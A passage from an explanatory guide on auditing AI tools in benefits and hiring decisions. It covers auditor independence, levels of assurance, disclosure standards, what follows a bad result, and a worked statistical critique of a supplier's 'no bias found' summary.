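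The most expensive part of such a test is usually the experts' time. If experienced staff spend an hour re-examining each of 200 files, the test takes more than five weeks of one person's work. For an office that handles 20,000 files a year, those 200 files are 1 per cent of the caseload. A small employer with 30 applicants a year would have too few cases to measure a gap, so it makes more sense for the supplier to pay for a test of the product and share the results. The supplier should still report results for each large customer separately, because pooled data from ten employers can hide that the tool works badly for women at one of them if it works well at the other nine.

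Suppliers also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The strength of this objection depends on what must be disclosed. A Local Law 144 audit needs only the number of people in each group and how many the tool selected, which reveals almost nothing about how the model works. A request for the weights or the full system prompt raises a more serious concern. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's, so the company can't decide the question alone. This procedure protects both sides reasonably well, but it is slow, and an applicant waiting for rent money may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

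Public bodies fear that applicants will use disclosed information to game the system, as the DWP argues about its fraud criteria. That can justify keeping a particular threshold or warning sign from the public, but not from an auditor bound by confidentiality. It doesn't justify withholding error rates by group, which would be of little help to a fraudster.

Another concern is that institutions and suppliers will game the audit. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most favourable result. An employer could have the tool tested on three sets of applicants and publish only the best ratio. Laws that let the audited party control the data are open to this. A better rule would require the auditor to register the dataset, groups and measures with the regulator before seeing any results, and the employer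 to file every completed audit, including any it chooses not to publish.

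## Judging the auditor and the audit report

Suppose the supplier of the benefits office's assistant sends the office a one-page audit summary. It has a consultancy's logo and a single finding, "impact ratio 0.91, no bias found". The office manager has to decide whether to renew the contract. She can't repeat the audit, but she can ask who did it and on what terms, and check whether the evidence supports the finding.

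### Who chose, paid and edited

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes how HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessments for campus and early-career hiring. ORCAA may have done competent work, but HireVue defined the scope of the audit and the extent of its impact. Critics said that HireVue misrepresented ORCAA's analysis and that the audit was too general to support any specific demand. HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

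Money can influence an auditor even if her fee doesn't depend on the result, because a satisfied client may hire her again. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. AI auditors may find that limit hard to meet because so few companies build frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues also want to separate auditing from consulting, require a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit.

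Based on these rules, the manager can ask the consultancy how much of its income comes from the supplier, whether it also advises the supplier on how to pass audits, and whether the supplier approached other auditors first. A supplier that asks three firms for proposals and hires the one with the narrowest test has influenced the result, even if that firm then works carefully.

Insurers, customers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay for the audit instead. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best. Several benefits offices that use the same assistant could jointly choose and pay an auditor, which would end the supplier's control over the choice. But an office that has publicly defended the assistant may not welcome a bad result.

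The manager should also find out who could change the report. A supplier needs a chance to correct factual errors in a draft, for example if the auditor tested the wrong settings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record with the auditors' replies. The contract should let the auditor publish the terms of the supplier's review, as METR did after its investigation at OpenAI.

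A company may also fix a fault before the auditor publishes. This helps future applicants, but a clean report may then describe a system that failed its first test. The auditor should report the results from before and after the fix, because caseworkers may have used the faulty version for months and the office may need to reopen the decisions they made with it.

If the supplier wrote the one-page summary, the consultancy may never have approved the words "no bias found". Brundage and colleagues propose that a company publish a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Without such a statement, the manager should ask the consultancy whether it agrees with the wording.

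A client can't easily judge an auditor's competence. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, with the power to inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation. In California, two measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who may audit AI systems, so an institution there should check their current text and status before hiring an auditor.

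### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

An auditor who works inside a company can read its logs, question its engineers and discover systems that outsiders don't know exist, but she depends on the company for that access. According to Birhane and colleagues, auditors with a contract can face retaliation or censorship, or have to narrow their scope until the results mean little. Auditors without a contract choose their own questions and publish freely, but they struggle to get information, and companies can ignore them, dispute their methods or retaliate against them.

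Two AI companies have recently promised more access of the first kind. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators' independence will depend on who selects them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

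The commitments apply to developers of frontier (the most capable) models, not to the institutions that use them. A benefits office might gain indirectly if an evaluator found a fault in its assistant's base model. But an evaluator inside the model company wouldn't normally see the office's files, the supplier's system prompt or the threshold for fast approval.

A small group of insiders may share the same blind spots, and one conflict of interest can compromise much of their work. A larger group of outsiders will probably try more varied tests. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. But outsiders can't test what the company keeps hidden.

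The benefits office could let one auditor under contract read the system prompt and the logs, and also give outside researchers and advice centres approval counts by group and a test account for invented applications. If the outsiders found a gap that the contracted auditor had missed, the office would have a reason to investigate.

An independent audit can still be poor. An academic with no ties to the supplier could test an old version of the assistant with 40 unrealistic files. Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goal, target, design, scope and communication can matter much more to its effect than whether the auditor has a contract.

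### Levels of assurance

Two honest auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves:

| Level | Typical work | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months of queries to several model versions, with some internal documents and interviews | Differences between the documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
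| 2: moderate | Several months, with partial access to model internals, interviews across departments and repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years, with white-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with short-notice inspections and records that reveal tampering | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts don't know about |

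At level 1, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call such work an audit. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

The proposal's cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. For an office with 20,000 applications a year, even the lowest estimate comes to $15 per application. Auditing a single assistant should take less work than auditing a frontier developer, but the proposal includes no comparable estimates for a single assistant and no test of the levels on a benefits office.

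Much of the proposal doesn't apply to institutions that only use AI. A benefits office doesn't need to account for the computing power used in training runs, or to prove its compliance to a rival state. The proposal's four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harmful social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. Unequal treatment of applicants might count as unintended behaviour, but it isn't a separate category, so the office's auditor has to add it.

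An auditor helps an office or employer most by stating the limits of her evidence. She could write, for example, "In three weeks of tests through a caseworker's account, we found no sign that changing the name altered the recommendation by more than three percentage points." Readers can see from this what she tested, how she tested it and how large an effect she could have missed, which they couldn't learn from "The system is fair."

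The proposal also says that if a company withholds evidence without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning she should count the refusal against the company. For example, if the supplier won't provide the history of the threshold for fast approval, the auditor shouldn't assume that the threshold stayed the same, and she should tell readers that she couldn't confirm this.

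Brundage and colleagues warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole system from a sound test of one part. The supplier may have commissioned an audit of its standard product, while the benefits office uses a version with different instructions. An employer could make the same mistake by relying on an audit of a scoring tool when another program has already rejected half the applicants. The auditor should state which parts she left out and which changes would invalidate her conclusions.

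### What a report should disclose

A reader can't apply any of these checks if the report omits the necessary facts. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of information to publish with the results, either as a separate document or within the report. It covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, including the version and the parts they excluded
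- how they did it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how they were selected and paid, and what conflicts of interest they had
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors.

Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published from 2023 to 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on their selection, pay and conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any details on this last subject, and those details tended to concern people hired to provide a human comparison for the AI, not the evaluators. None of the 20 reports explicitly stated what would make its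 findings obsolete.

Rules and voluntary standards did little to fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks. Eight covered disclosure about selection, pay and conflicts of interest, and only two covered access and resources.

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report could earn full marks on review if it disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. The sample also includes developers' reports on their own models, and the newest report dates from February 2025, so the sample provides little evidence about current audits of benefits or hiring tools. A completed card can also contain false information, but it gives the manager specific statements to check, such as the test dates or the auditor's other contracts.

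Staufer and colleagues also interviewed experts, some of whom said policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge. The most important limitations therefore belong on the first page. If the confidence interval appears only in an appendix, the people who decide on the contract may never see it.

### What happens after a bad result

Even a thorough audit may change nothing. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined audits by journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. They found that only some of this work had consequences for the organisations concerned. Academic auditors rarely presented their findings with demands for concrete change. The effects of consultancies' audits were often unclear, partly because little information about them was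 public.

Some investigations changed decisions about people. Birhane and colleagues credit the British legal organisation Foxglove with work that led to the reversal of an A-level grading algorithm and stopped the Home Office from using another algorithm to sort visa applications. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

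In these cases, a named organisation faced a specific challenge, and a court, a regulator or public pressure could force it to respond. Birhane and colleagues similarly conclude that audits have more effect when they name their target and specify what it should do. Their evidence can't show how often each type of audit succeeds, because they selected prominent organisations outside academia, and effects are hard to trace. Academic work can also take years to have an effect. *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial facial analysis, eventually led companies to improve their systems.

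An audit without consequences can do harm if it reassures people. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses Birhane and colleagues' warning about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to appear accountable when they are not. It adds that an audit needs to state the problem and the goal as well as describe its methods.

The benefits office can follow that advice by deciding before the test what it will do about each possible result. For example, it could agree that if a paired test shows that names affect the recommendations, it will suspend them, reopen the affected cases, and end the contract if the supplier hasn't fixed the fault within 60 days. The report should name the person responsible and give the date of the next test. If the office waits until it has seen a bad result to make these decisions, it will be tempted to call the result inconclusive to avoid the expense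 and disruption of acting on it.

### Reading the one-page summary

The manager asks for the numbers behind the supplier's summary and learns that the assistant recommended fast approval for 60 of 200 applicants in group A and 15 of 55 in group B. The rates are 30.0 and 27.3 per cent, so the impact ratio of 0.91 is correct. But it rests on very few people. With two fewer recommendations in group B, it would have been 0.79, just below the four-fifths benchmark.

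She can calculate the uncertainty with the Katz method, which uses the logarithm of the ratio:

Standard error = √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/15 − 1/55) = 0.245

95 per cent interval = 0.91 × e^(±1.96 × 0.245) = 0.56 to 1.47

The data are compatible with group B receiving fast approvals at anywhere from just over half of group A's rate to almost 50 per cent above it.

The statement "no bias found" is narrowly accurate, but the audit had little chance of finding any. If the true rates were 30 and 24 per cent, a ratio of 0.80, an audit with this sample size would detect a significant gap only about 15 per cent of the time. Even if the true ratio were 0.60, it would detect one only about half the time. To get the same ratio of 0.91 with an interval entirely above 0.80, the auditor would need about 1,200 files from each group.

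Vadlamani and colleagues suggest treating an audit as an estimate of the risk that a system violates a requirement. On that view, the manager should ask how large a disparity the audit can rule out. This audit can rule out only ratios below about 0.56, which is far too weak a result to justify renewing the contract.

A larger sample wouldn't settle the question on its own, because the ratio takes no account of differences between the applicants' cases. The summary also leaves out other information that the manager needs:

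| Missing information | Why it matters | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The supplier may have changed the model, instructions or threshold since the test | Test dates, model identifier, prompt fingerprint and threshold |
| Access | The supplier could have chosen 255 favourable files | Who selected the files, and what the auditor could see |
| Realistic context | The test may have used another customer's files or settings | Results from this office's files, run through the caseworkers' screen |
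| Staff leanings | A neutral question doesn't show whether the assistant follows a caseworker's suspicion | The same files with leanings in both directions |
| Human stage | Caseworkers may treat similar recommendations differently | Final decisions by group, and the results of a planted-error test |
| Follow-up | Nobody has promised to act on a bad result | A responsible person, a deadline and a date for the next test |

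Until the supplier provides this information, the summary should read:

> The assistant recommended fast approval for 60 of 200 applicants in group A (30 per cent) and 15 of 55 in group B (27 per cent). The impact ratio is 0.91, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.56 to 1.47. The sample is too small to show whether the assistant favours either group or to rule out a serious disadvantage for group B. The comparison does not account for differences between the applicants' cases. We do not know which version was tested, how the files were selected, how the assistant responds to caseworkers' views, or what caseworkers finally decided. Readers should not treat this result as evidence that the assistant is unbiased.

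The manager could extend the contract for a few months on condition that the supplier allows a better test. She may have to wait a long time for 1,200 applications from group B, but an auditor could run a paired test of names on about 700 existing files straight away.
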